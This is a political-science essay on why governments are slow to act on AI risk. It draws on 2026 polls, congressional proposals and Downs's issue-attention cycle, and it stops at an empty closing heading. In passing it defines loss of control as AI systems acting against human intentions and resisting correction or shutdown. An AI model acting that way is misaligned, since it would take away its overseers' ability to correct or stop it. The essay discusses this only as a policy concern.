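# Attention cycles and competing priorities as limits on acting on AI risk

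## Why a known danger may get no political response

Public and official interest in a problem rises and falls, and each problem competes with many others for the attention of the same ministers, committees and newspapers. Political scientists use these two facts to explain why governments can fail to act on a well-known danger for years. The same explanation may apply to artificial intelligence (AI). Prominent people have warned that it could do catastrophic harm, but binding rules have been slow to follow.

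In 2023 AI scientists and the chief executives of leading AI companies declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has since put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, has warned of autonomous systems that may evade human control, and the House of Lords Library covered his warning in a briefing for peers. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 UK lawmakers backed a campaign for the government to recognise "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, as a threat to national and global security.

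Lawmakers, however, have passed few laws on AI risk. The accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals in the US Congress on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) by early December. One was still a discussion draft, and none had passed. The Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

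AI risk has drawn some political response in the United States. Several states have begun to pass AI laws, and the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues interpret one of the three federal proposals, a licensing scheme, as in effect formalising what the administration already does. But the country lacks a national statute that obliges every frontier developer to meet safety requirements and that the next president could not simply drop.

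The risks discussed here are loss of control and large-scale misuse. In loss of control, AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. In large-scale misuse, people use AI for harms such as major cyberattacks or biological weapons. Data centres, jobs and AI chip exports also count as AI issues in political debate, but they matter here mainly because they compete with these two risks for political attention. A legislator who spends a month on electricity prices near data centres has worked on AI without addressing loss of control.

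### Attention, concern, salience and agenda

The argument depends on distinguishing four things that people mix up in everyday speech. Attention is the time and effort that the public, the press or an institution spends on an issue in a given period. Concern is how bad or likely people think a problem is when asked about it. Salience is how much weight they give it relative to other issues, for instance when they vote. An agenda is the short list of issues that an institution is actively working on. The textbook chapter *Agendas and Agenda Setting* quotes the political scientist John Kingdon's definition of an agenda as the subjects to which officials "are paying some serious attention at any given time".

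Suppose a voter thinks hospital waiting times in her region are dreadful, and in spring she says health care is the issue that decides her vote. During a summer of wildfires, she still thinks the waiting times are dreadful, so her concern has not changed. But she now names the fires as the most important issue, so the salience of health care has dropped. Her attention to it has also fallen, since she has read nothing about hospitals in three weeks. Health care may still be on the agenda, because a committee that took up a hospital bill in spring may still be working on it. Good Authority, a political science site, describes this pattern, in which a hot summer or a flood leads people to set aside their worries about crime or health care although neither has improved.

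AI risk appears to show the same split. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that the public broadly supports strong AI rules but ranks AI low compared with other issues. High support for rules therefore doesn't show that people consider AI a priority.

Salience is also harder to measure than its definition suggests. Pollsters usually ask for "the most important problem" facing the country. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared the answers with those to a question about the most important *issue* and found them strikingly similar. Answers to both questions mostly reflect how bad people think conditions are. The standard measure of salience therefore captures a good deal of concern as well, and a low rank for AI may mean only that respondents have not yet seen anything go wrong in their own lives.

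### Plentiful information, scarce attention

Publishing more reports about a neglected danger may not help, because reading them takes attention. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", since information uses up the attention of whoever receives it. In the extract reprinted by Conversable Economist (2015), Simon adds that most of the burden falls on the receiver, who may spend hours reading a newspaper after buying it. A new unit in an organisation relieves the others only if it absorbs more information than it sends out. By that standard, a think tank that publishes a fortnightly paper on AI risk slightly worsens a minister's shortage of attention.

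Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner applied this point to government in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). They argue that agencies, interest groups, think tanks and academics give officials plenty of information for free, whereas economists tend to treat information as a good that buyers must search and pay for. The hard task is winnowing, which means setting aside for now the problems that can wait. Most formal accounts of decision-making skip this step, since they take the problem as given and cover only the choice of solution.

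The political response to a danger like AI depends on what else is competing for attention, as well as on the strength of the warning. A warning strong enough to produce a law in a quiet year may produce nothing in a crowded one. Jones and Baumgartner call this a crowding effect and stress that it can set priorities unintentionally. AI risk can go unaddressed without anyone deciding it is unimportant, if other issues keep coming first.

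The theory predicts a poor match between signal and response, which can mean overreaction as well as neglect. Its proponents argue that governments overreact to vague signals, and they cite the invasion of Iraq over "weapons of mass destruction". Scarce attention could therefore explain inaction on AI, but it would explain a sudden and ill-judged law about equally well, so either explanation needs independent evidence.

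Policymakers often neglect known problems outside AI too. *Agenda-setting*, a textbook chapter on the European Union, asks why the EU took up overweight in 2005, when the condition and its associated illnesses had been apparent long before. Its answer starts from the rule that an issue must get attention before anyone can act on it. Signé (2026) writes in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* that policymakers at every level have limited attention and resources, so only some problems reach the agenda, and some of those never lead to a policy.

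### The argument in four premises

Applied to AI, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. The people who could act on AI risk know enough to act.
2. Action on a costly, contested problem needs high priority for many months.
3. Attention is scarce and fades, rival issues displace it, and elections set its timetable.
4. So priority, more than knowledge, is what is mainly missing.

The third premise combines four limits. Scarcity means an institution can work seriously on only a few issues at once, even in a calm year. Decay means attention to an issue falls over time after the event that raised it, whether or not another issue competes for that attention (Anthony Downs's "issue-attention cycle" is the classic account). Crowding out means an issue loses attention or concern because another has gained it. Election timing means the electoral calendar determines when legislators are able and willing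 to act, however much they care.

These limits call for different remedies. If attention is scarce, a specialised committee or agency might help by adding people to work on the issue. Because attention fades, a bill that is ready on the day of an accident is more useful than a better one a year later. When another crisis competes for attention, advocates can wait for it to pass or tie their cause to it. They can also plan around election dates.

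Two rival explanations each deny a different part of the argument. The first is ignorance, meaning that officials do not yet understand or believe the danger. The second is opposition from what political scientists call veto players, the people or bodies whose consent a law needs.

### What would count against each premise

The evidence on whether officials know enough is mixed. Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on superintelligence, briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) judged that 80 to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of a chatbot. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of an AI policy think tank, reports that 40 members of Congress,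 or 7%, have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across the board). It estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers worldwide have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. Despite its title, the post attributes inaction to ignorance, because it traces the lack of will to a lack of belief in the risk.

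Both witnesses brief policymakers for a living, and the post's author tells readers to discount for that. Public discussion is also a poor measure of knowledge, since a senator who understands the risk but sees no gain in talking about it is counted among the uninformed 93%. García Martínez's own explanation of what she found is that "Capacity is the main limiting factor". An MP has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituency business, and the MPs she met often said they wanted to learn more but had no time. If she is right, ignorance is partly a result of scarce attention, and evidence for one diagnosis is to some extent evidence for the other.

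Briefing lawmakers is a way to test whether they fail to act on AI risk because they don't know enough or because other priorities take their attention. One in three of the lawmakers García Martínez briefed agreed to back a public statement that names extinction risk and calls for binding rules, and by February 2026 the campaign had over 100 supporters. The information had a real effect, although lawmakers who accept a meeting on AI are not a random sample, and signing a statement takes little effort. If briefed officials went on to spend months working on the issue while their unbriefed colleagues did not, that would be strong evidence that lack of knowledge had held them back. If they signed and went back to other business, competing priorities would remain a plausible explanation. Lawmakers also need to know what action they can take. In García Martínez's later *What We Learned from Briefing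 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, a parliamentarian interrupts a briefing to say that they could go home "very aware and still not know what to do".

The claim that laws need months of high priority would fail if costly and contested laws often passed quickly or with little attention. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) support a narrower version in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*. They argue that communities of specialists handle most issues most of the time, making small adjustments out of public view. Major change requires that an issue reach top institutions such as Congress and the presidency, which take up one or a few issues at a time. A modest duty to report incidents might therefore pass without much priority, but a licensing regime probably would not.

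Everett and Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that Senator John Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects, for a bill requiring companies to keep a "kill switch" for their AI systems. He was certain that no fuller AI bill could pass before the November midterm elections and thought one probably could not pass in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the seating of the new Congress. In December, some lawmakers still wanted a kill switch requirement. AI may also have to remain a priority after a bill passes. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues rate the strongest of the three proposals, would take effect only after 18 months.

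A long period in which AI risk held or gained attention, whatever else happened, would be evidence against the premise that competing issues crowd it out. There are some signs of this. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. On a simple reading, the premise predicts that an election would push AI down the agenda, not up. But the poll combined AI and data centres in one question, so voters angry about their electricity bills could have said yes without being concerned about AI risk.

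The conclusion does not follow from the premises as they stand, because they show that priority is necessary and hard to get, but not that it is sufficient. A bill can have everyone's attention and still fail because a veto player opposes it. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports both problems. Two Senate leaders described a shortage of time. Majority Leader John Thune wondered whether his own AI bill would gain traction "with everything going on right now", and his deputy John Barrasso pointed to a tight timeline and other priorities. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Trump took positions on the merits. Johnson called the fear that AI could wipe out humanity overstated and said that the companies could regulate themselves, while Trump called the issue a "hoax".

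Even the complaints about time are weak evidence that limited attention is what prevents action on AI. Senate leaders largely decide what fills the Senate's calendar, and "we are very busy" can also be a polite way to refuse. Disputes over jurisdiction matter too. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. A better test would look at periods when AI was at the top of the agenda. If bills still failed because of substantive objections, opposition is the better explanation. If former blockers gave way as attention rose, the better explanation is that AI had been a low priority.

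Opponents' power to block action on a known danger may come partly from public inattention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions decide the outcome more than any popular mandate does, which favours a well-funded industry. On that view, more public attention would weaken the opponents' power.

Even if AI becomes a political priority, the attention may go to other issues than its most serious risks. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht warns that people may come to understand that AI carries risks but badly misunderstand which ones, partly because many of its critics see the technology as a scam rather than as powerful. On 9 November 2026, less than a week after the midterms, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also shield electricity customers from the costs of data centres. At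 the time, two of the three serious proposals on frontier AI had not yet appeared.

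## What the public already believes about AI risk, and how it ranks it

The first premise is about people with the power to act on AI risk, mostly lawmakers. Voters matter here because lawmakers answer to them, and because lawmakers probably already know about a danger that most voters believe in.

In October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos found that 62% of American voters thought AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, and majorities thought the administration and Congress took the risk too lightly. The 62% had barely changed since August 2025, so most voters already thought the danger was possible before the AI news of the following year. Their answers don't show how likely they think it is, since someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand can agree that AI *could* endanger humankind, and so can someone who expects disaster within ten years.

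*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 1,000 registered voters by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm. The survey defined superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Of these voters, 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over such a system, and 58% opposed companies building it. The answers are better evidence of concern than the Reuters/Ipsos figure, because respondents had to make a prediction. But some may never have considered the idea before, and defining the AI as better than humans at strategy and persuasion makes a gloomy answer more likely.

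Voters also want AI regulated. In May, 40% of registered voters told Fox News that it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). In the autumn, Quinnipiac University found that nearly three-quarters of voters were more likely to back a candidate who supports stricter guardrails on AI. In WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds*, the Quinnipiac analyst Tim Malloy paraphrases the question as a choice between a candidate who is "into the guardrails" and would slow AI down a bit, and one who wants to press ahead. Respondents gave up nothing by choosing the guardrails, so someone who votes on the basis of petrol prices and would never switch parties over AI could still sincerely pick the cautious candidate.

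Much of this concern has little to do with loss of control. In March, seven in ten adults told Quinnipiac University that AI would cut jobs (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Third Way, a centre-left think tank, surveyed 1,000 registered voters in July, and Whittaker (2026) concluded in *Proceed with Caution* that they worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families. So a voter who calls AI regulation urgent may be thinking of her job or her children's phones. A lawmaker could satisfy many such voters with a bill on layoffs or data privacy.

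### AI's place among other issues

AI seems much less important to the public when pollsters ask about it alongside other issues. Pew Research Center (2026) reported on 8 October that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which placed it 11th of 16 issues. The economy led with 84%, and health care (68%), immigration (59%) and violent crime (52%) also ranked above AI.

In a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, about eight in ten registered voters said lowering the cost of living should be among Congress's highest priorities, and roughly seven in ten said the same of ending the war with Iran, according to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*. Around four in ten chose new laws regulating AI, about half the share that chose the cost of living.

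The economy, health care and the Iran war also led Gallup's October ratings, according to Saad's (2026) *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*. UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections* reports that, of 1,057 registered voters whom Gallup telephoned between 1 and 19 October, 50% called the economy extremely important, 50% health care and 47% the war. Climate change came last of 11 issues with 29%. Gallup's "extremely important" is a stricter test than Pew's "very important", which is probably why the economy scores 50% in one poll and 84% in the other. Levels from different polls are therefore hard to compare. Fox's 40% "extremely urgent" for AI regulation doesn't show that it ranks close to the economy, at 50% in Gallup's poll, because Fox asked about the urgency of regulation and Gallup about the importance of an issue to people's votes.

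Even AI's rank depends on which issues a poll lists. UA.News' *Emerson ranked war with Iran first among voting factors* reports that in September the pollster Emerson found AI regulation immediately behind immigration and gasoline prices among the factors it assessed. That sounds much better than AI's 11th place of 16 in Pew's poll, but Emerson asked about AI *regulation*, and its list had gasoline prices where Pew's had energy policy. Pew's poll is more informative because it gives a figure for each issue. AI came 40 points behind the economy but ahead of five other issues, including environment and climate policy (41%).

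A middling rank also doesn't rule out political attention. Pew's 44% for AI is one point behind gun policy and two behind abortion, and politicians campaign on both of those issues. In the AP-NORC poll, AI laws drew about as much support as investigating the Trump administration, which the House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had named among his party's priorities. One likely reason the party made the investigations a priority is that about six in ten Democratic voters wanted them. A party can prioritize an issue because its own supporters care about it, even if the country as a whole ranks it low.

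Concern about AI may be splitting along party lines. Pew found that 54% of voters who favoured Democratic candidates called AI very important, against 34% of those who favoured Republicans. It ranked ninth among issues for the Democratic group and twelfth for the Republican one. Some of the gap may have little to do with AI. Saad reports that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did this year, and voters seem to give problems more weight when the other party governs. The share of Democratic voters who called the economy very important rose from 65% before the 2022 midterms, under a Democratic president, to 88% in 2026, while the share among Republican voters fell from 92% to 82%. If AI follows the same pattern, Democrats could lose some of their interest in it once their own party is responsible for AI policy.

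### The exit poll

NBC's exit poll on election day seemed to contradict the low ranking. It found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Free Press Journal, *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*). Lau and colleagues thought voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy. Yet in October only 3% of voters had told NBC that AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country. Britschgi (2026), in *It Was a Data Center Election After All*, describes how commentators used the 3% figure to play the issue down before the exit poll drew attention to it again.

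These numbers are compatible, partly because of what the exit-poll question covered. Journalists describe the item differently: Free Press Journal has "AI and data centers", Britschgi has "AI data centers", and *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports the same result (23% "crucial" plus 33% "major") as a finding about data centres alone. If voters were asked about "AI data centres", someone who feared superintelligence but didn't mind a data centre nearby had no obvious way to say so.

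The exit poll can't show how many of the 56% had AI itself in mind, but another survey gives a rough idea. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers report asking 1,000 adults in August to explain in their own words why they opposed a data centre in their community. Environmental damage came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility bills in 10%, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. By those figures, about one in five of the reasons concerned AI, and distrusting the industry is not the same as fearing that people will lose control of AI.

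Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, argues in Nazzaro and Frazin's article that data centres represent voters' fear that AI will replace them, along with their anger about energy prices. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) offers some support. It reports that a majority of voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that these voters opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. This doesn't show whether views on AI or views on data centres moved votes, and a fear of losing one's job to AI would produce the same pattern as a fear of extinction.

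The question's format explains more of the gap than its wording does. The exit poll let voters call any number of issues a major factor. Roughly nine in ten named government corruption, and about as many named the cost of living (CBS News, 2026), so 56% for AI is comparatively low. Pollsters get far smaller numbers when respondents must pick one issue. In July, Pew Research Center asked registered voters, in an open-ended question, which one issue they would most like their congressional candidates to talk about. Pew lists every answer that at least 4% gave, and AI isn't on the list.

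| Poll | What respondents did | AI's result | Leading issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May (Balara) | Judged the urgency of AI regulation | 77% extremely or very urgent | Not applicable |
| NBC exit poll, November (Free Press Journal) | Judged whether it was a factor in their vote | 56% crucial or major, with data centres | Corruption and living costs, about 90% (CBS News) |
| Pew, October (Pew Research Center) | Rated 16 issues one by one | 44% very important | Economy, 84% |
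| AP-NORC, before the election (National Herald) | Said what Congress should treat as a high priority | About 40% for new AI laws | Living costs, about 80% |
| Pew, July (Pew Research Center) | Named one issue in their own words | Under 4% | Economy, 29% |
| NBC, October (Britschgi) | Named the most important issue | 3%, for AI data centres | Cost of living, a plurality |

News between the October polls and the vote on 3 November could in principle have made AI a higher priority for voters. Public ratings jump after shocking events. In June 2022, after a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, 55% of voters told Gallup that gun policy was extremely important, but by October that had fallen 17 points to 38%, according to The Hill's *Economy, abortion, crime top voters' concerns before midterms*. A real rise from 3% to 56% would be about three times as large and would have happened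 in a few weeks rather than four months. In Lau and colleagues' account, the biggest AI story of those weeks was a scandal about the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, which raised questions about chip exports to China and had nothing to do with losing control of AI.

Voters who had to pick one issue on election day still put AI behind the economy and the state of democracy, which CBS's respondents ranked first and second. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most voters in the AP Voter Poll, which covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, named one of those two as the country's top issue. SSRS interviewed tens of thousands of voters for several news organisations, with a margin of error of 0.6 points, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026). With samples of that size, the differences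 between polls come from what pollsters asked rather than from chance.

Britschgi defends the exit poll on other grounds. He points out that nobody would have named data centres as their top issue in 2024, so 3% is a real rise, and that voters who fear higher electricity prices will often say "cost of living" when a pollster asks for one issue. He is probably right about both. But his argument ties concern about data centres to the cost of living, so it doesn't show that voters rank the risk of losing control of AI any higher.

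### What voters and lawmakers don't know

The evidence so far suggests that most voters think AI is dangerous and want rules for it, but lack a reason to rank it above food prices. People can hold a belief without knowing much about the subject, though, and such beliefs may change as soon as someone argues against them.

A June poll suggests that question wording can easily shift opinions about AI. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters about a data centre in their community. With no AI-specific rules attached, 57% said to keep it out. Opposition fell to 38% when safety guardrails were attached, according to the institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026). The 19-point drop is odd because rules on AI safety do nothing about a data centre's noise or water use. Perhaps many people care about AI safety but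 mention it only when a pollster brings it up, in which case the open answers in Talking Points Memo understate their concern. Or perhaps the word "guardrails" made the project sound more responsible, and a phrase such as "heavy federal regulation" would have raised opposition again. The institute prefers the explanation that voters want rules, but its result fits both explanations.

It is also unclear whether more information would make people more worried. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* compares how much Americans had heard about AI with how much they had used it. When both were considered together, greater use predicted a less negative view of what AI would do to the country, while how much people had heard made no detectable difference. If ignorance were keeping concern down, people who had heard more should have been more concerned.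 But the finding is weak evidence about what a proper briefing would do, because people don't learn about loss of control from headlines about chatbots.

The link between use and optimism may matter more for lawmakers. García Martínez found that most of the UK parliamentarians she briefed knew AI from occasionally using a chatbot. If the American pattern holds for British politicians, this use would tend to make them more relaxed about AI. They could feel better informed than they were ten years ago without ever having heard why an AI system might resist correction.

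Congressional aides seem to favour a government role in regulating AI but doubt that voters see the issue as a priority. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 86% of respondents to a survey of aides by CNCT's Capitol Pulse said government should come first in regulating AI, including 77% of Republicans and 96% of Democrats. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that in April 2026 only 6% of senior staff placed AI and data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. Polls that ask voters to pick one top issue suggest that the staff were about right.

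Few of the same staff expected Congress to pass an AI law. In the April survey, 11% thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass in the current Congress, compared with 43% for online protections for children and 37% for cryptocurrency market rules, according to Punchbowl News. In a 2023 edition, 13% expected AI regulation to pass that year, Punchbowl News reported. The questions differ, since one covers a year and the other a whole Congress. Even so, three years of warnings had not made an AI law seem more likely to the people who would have to draft it, as one would expect if lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle.

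Other evidence from Capitol Hill suggests that some members of Congress want to act on AI but don't know how. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says that aides keep telling him "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction from the boss. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* also quotes him on a shortage of technical talent in Congress, especially on the right. If these aides are typical, officials will not know enough to act on AI even when they start paying more attention to it.

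A House roundtable with AI executives and academics shows how many different issues a member of Congress can include under "AI". The account on Rep. Min's website mentions fears of destruction, but Representative Yassamin Ansari asked about AI's use in the war with Iran, its energy consumption and its effects on the climate. These are reasonable questions for a legislator, though none would lead to a law on loss of control. Elsewhere in the Capitol that day, other members were debating surveillance powers, the war and the budget of the Department of Homeland Security.

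How much lawmakers need to know about AI risk depends on what they want to pass. Amodei puts the chance of a very bad outcome at one in four, while others who know the technology well think such figures are far too high. Suppose one senator accepts Amodei's number and another settles on one in a hundred. Both could reasonably vote to require companies to report accidents and hire outside auditors, because even a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies the small cost. They would disagree about a power to block the release of new models, because it could cost the industry a great deal. Briefings can't settle that disagreement while the experts are still divided about the risk.

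The premise therefore holds best for modest laws. A majority of voters accept that AI could get out of control, most aides think that government should regulate it, and neither group needs a precise probability to support a duty to report incidents. To decide on a licensing regime or a halt to development, officials would need to know much more about which systems are dangerous and which safeguards work, and that knowledge might change their votes in either direction. Some members of Congress seem to see this gap in knowledge. In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. According to Lau and colleagues, when an AI system malfunctions, the caucus is to ask its contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies what went wrong, then tell the rest of Congress.

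## The issue-attention cycle and whether AI fits it

Most American voters thought AI could be dangerous well before the 2026 midterms, but few ranked it as their top issue. One possible reason is that public interest in a problem tends to fade before anyone has solved it. The best-known version of this idea is in *Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972), published soon after pollution became a national issue in the United States. Downs argued that American attention rarely stays on one domestic issue for long, "even if it involves a continuing problem of crucial importance to society". He wanted to know whether people stay interested long enough to create the political pressure that real change needs.

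Anthony Downs described the issue-attention cycle as a sequence of five stages that vary in length but almost always come in the same order. He attributed the cycle more to the nature of certain problems and the way the media interact with the public than to changes in real conditions. The blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints most of his description and points to a similar pattern in Gallup's surveys of the country's most important problem, where the economy is a constant worry and almost everything else comes and goes.

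### The five stages

In the pre-problem stage, some experts or interest groups worry about a bad social condition that most of the public hasn't noticed. Downs observed that conditions are usually far worse at this stage than once the public becomes interested, citing racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States. So severity alone doesn't bring a problem to public attention. A series of dramatic events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, often does.

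The public then discovers the problem, and is both alarmed by it and very confident that society can solve it soon. Downs traced this confidence to American political habits. Voters press leaders to claim that every problem has a solution, and they tend to see obstacles as external to the structure of society, so they expect enough effort to remove them.

The confidence fades as people learn that a solution would take both money and sacrifices by large groups, because the problem often comes from something that benefits millions. Cars, for example, cause smog and traffic jams, but they also let people travel, so people keep buying them. Sometimes a new technology removes the harm, and people have to give up only money. At first Americans tend to expect such a fix for nearly every problem.

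In Downs's account, interest declines as more people realize what solving the problem would require of them. Some get discouraged, others feel threatened by thinking about the problem and suppress the thought, and others get bored. Most people feel some mixture of these. By this time another issue has usually reached its own stage of alarmed discovery, and its novelty draws people away. Downs therefore attributes the decline both to people's reactions to the problem and to competition from newer issues.

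In the post-problem stage the issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes that government set up at the height of interest usually survive. The Office of Economic Opportunity, a product of the "War on Poverty" of the 1960s, still existed when Downs was writing, although poverty had faded as a central issue. An old problem can also become attached to whatever issue dominates next. For these reasons Downs expected a problem that had gone through the cycle to get more attention on average than one the public had never discovered. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) later found that organisational activity in government peaks during the height of public concern or just after it.

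Simonpoli, in a student guide on a London School of Economics blog, applies the stages to racism in the United States. After a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, protests spread around the world and people filled social media with black squares. Within months most of them had moved on. Simonpoli cites data from 2015 to 2022 showing that police shot and killed 6 black people per million, compared with 2.4 white people.

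### Three conditions, tested on AI

Downs did not expect every problem to go through the cycle. According to the extract in *Issue-attention cycle*, those that do generally have three features to some degree:

1. Most people suffer from the problem much less than some minority does.
2. The suffering comes from social arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority.
3. The problem has no intrinsically exciting qualities, or no longer has them.

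Each feature helps explain the decline. When only a minority suffers from a problem, most people have nothing in their own lives to remind them of it. Downs usually put this minority at under 15% of the population for poverty, crime and similar problems. When many people benefit from the problem's cause, solving it would mean giving up some of those benefits. And reporters drop dull problems because much of the public consumes news "as a form of entertainment" (Downs, quoted in Simonpoli).

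AI meets the condition about who suffers, because the condition concerns suffering that people feel now. A loss of control over AI could harm everyone, but it hasn't happened, so the public gets even fewer reminders of it than of a problem that hurts one person in ten. That would explain why Third Way found voters most worried about immediate risks. The condition would stop holding only after a disaster that hurt a large part of the population, which AI safety laws aim to prevent.

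Data centres differ from loss of control on this point. Kostoulas (2022), in *'Up With Ecology'*, a master's thesis on Dutch environmental coverage, illustrates the condition with an airport. People who live far away understand that the noise is unpleasant but don't feel compelled to act. Like an airport, a data centre bothers its neighbours, but it may also raise electricity bills for people who never see it. That may be one reason data centres became an election issue and loss of control did not.

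Whether AI meets the condition about benefits depends on the remedy. Many people find chatbots useful, and investors have a great deal of money in the companies that make them. Annenberg found that people who use AI more expect less harm from it, which suggests that users have something to protect. Drivers cause smog by driving, so reducing it places a burden on each of them. But someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters could go on doing so if the developer had to hire outside auditors for its next model. A ban on building more capable models would affect users much more, because they would lose future products.

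The condition also covers benefits to a powerful minority, and AI fits this part well. Downs gave the example of a rule against spending fuel taxes on public transport, which served car owners and the highway lobby at the expense of the urban poor. The companies that build frontier models are in a similar position to that lobby. But this changes how the cycle would work, because a company with billions at stake doesn't get discouraged or bored. If a modest AI law would cost the public little, people wouldn't lose interest because they realised what it would cost them. Their attention would have to fall for another reason, such as a rival crisis.

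People may also find it easier to stay angry about a problem when a few companies cause it. Simonpoli argues that racism is hard to tackle partly because it has no small group of villains, whereas people can blame the fossil fuel industry for climate change without changing their own behaviour. Voters can blame AI developers in the same way.

AI fits worst on Downs's condition that the problem is not exciting, or no longer is. Downs pointed out that interest in the causes of the riots declined sharply once television stopped showing riots every night. But AI developers keep releasing new models, and each release or incident gives reporters a new story. A machine that its makers may be unable to control is also a much more dramatic subject than sewage or school funding.

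Exciting news about AI often has little to do with catastrophic risk, as with the Nvidia scandal before the midterms. The public may also get used to incidents in which nobody dies and notice later ones less. AI could then always be in the news while the danger of losing control of it comes up only now and then.

Downs's conditions do not give a clear forecast for AI. AI has almost no present victims and has powerful beneficiaries, which should make interest fade, but it also generates an unusual amount of news, which should keep reviving interest. Downs gave no rule for weighing one condition against another. A reasonable guess is that interest in AI risk will rise and partly fall many times instead of going through one long cycle.

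### Which stage AI is in

At the end of 2026 someone could make a case for almost any of the five stages.

The gap between experts and the public on AI fits the pre-problem stage. Experts have warned since 2023 that AI could cause extinction, yet hardly any voters name AI as their top issue. Most voters do think AI could get out of control, though, so in some sense the public has already discovered the problem.

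Some politicians are behaving as Downs would expect during alarmed discovery. Senator Kennedy's "kill switch" bill and the voluntary accord between President Trump and the technology chiefs both look like quick fixes. But Downs describes this discovery as sudden, and public concern about losing control of AI had barely changed in more than a year. The public also lacks confidence that the problem can be solved, since most voters expect humans to keep little or no control over superintelligent AI.

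The third stage concerns the costs of controlling AI, such as delayed products or business lost to China, and few voters have had any reason to consider them. Many voters are angry about data centres and electricity prices, but those are costs of building AI. Institutions already exist, including several state laws and the new AI caucus in the House, which would fit the post-problem stage. But governments can also create institutions early, so these are weak evidence of where public interest is heading.

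AI is hard to place in the cycle partly because the term covers several issues, which may be at different stages. Data centres might be in the middle of alarmed discovery while loss of control has hardly left the pre-problem stage. Different measures also suggest different stages, since concern about AI is high and steady but its salience is low.

The stages are also hard to identify as they happen, because Downs gave no length for any of them and wrote that the third becomes the fourth "almost imperceptibly". People at the time can't tell whether a quiet month is the start of a long decline or a pause before the next incident. Anyone who explains every rise in attention as discovery and every fall as decline will never find evidence against the cycle.

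AI also doesn't fit Downs's assumption that a problem exists in full before the public notices it. The risk of losing control of AI probably grows as developers build more capable systems, so the danger could be greatest after the public has lost interest. In that case, a rise and fall of attention in 2026 would be worse for policy than the same cycle over an existing problem such as malnutrition, because the institutions it left behind would be designed for weaker systems.

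The cycle's explanation for why attention declines is easier to test than its stages. If people lose interest because they have realised the cost, support for rules on AI should weaken before or as attention falls. If another issue displaces AI, people should keep supporting the rules but name AI less often as a top problem. Polls on pollution in the 1970s allow roughly this comparison.

### How the forecast for ecology turned out

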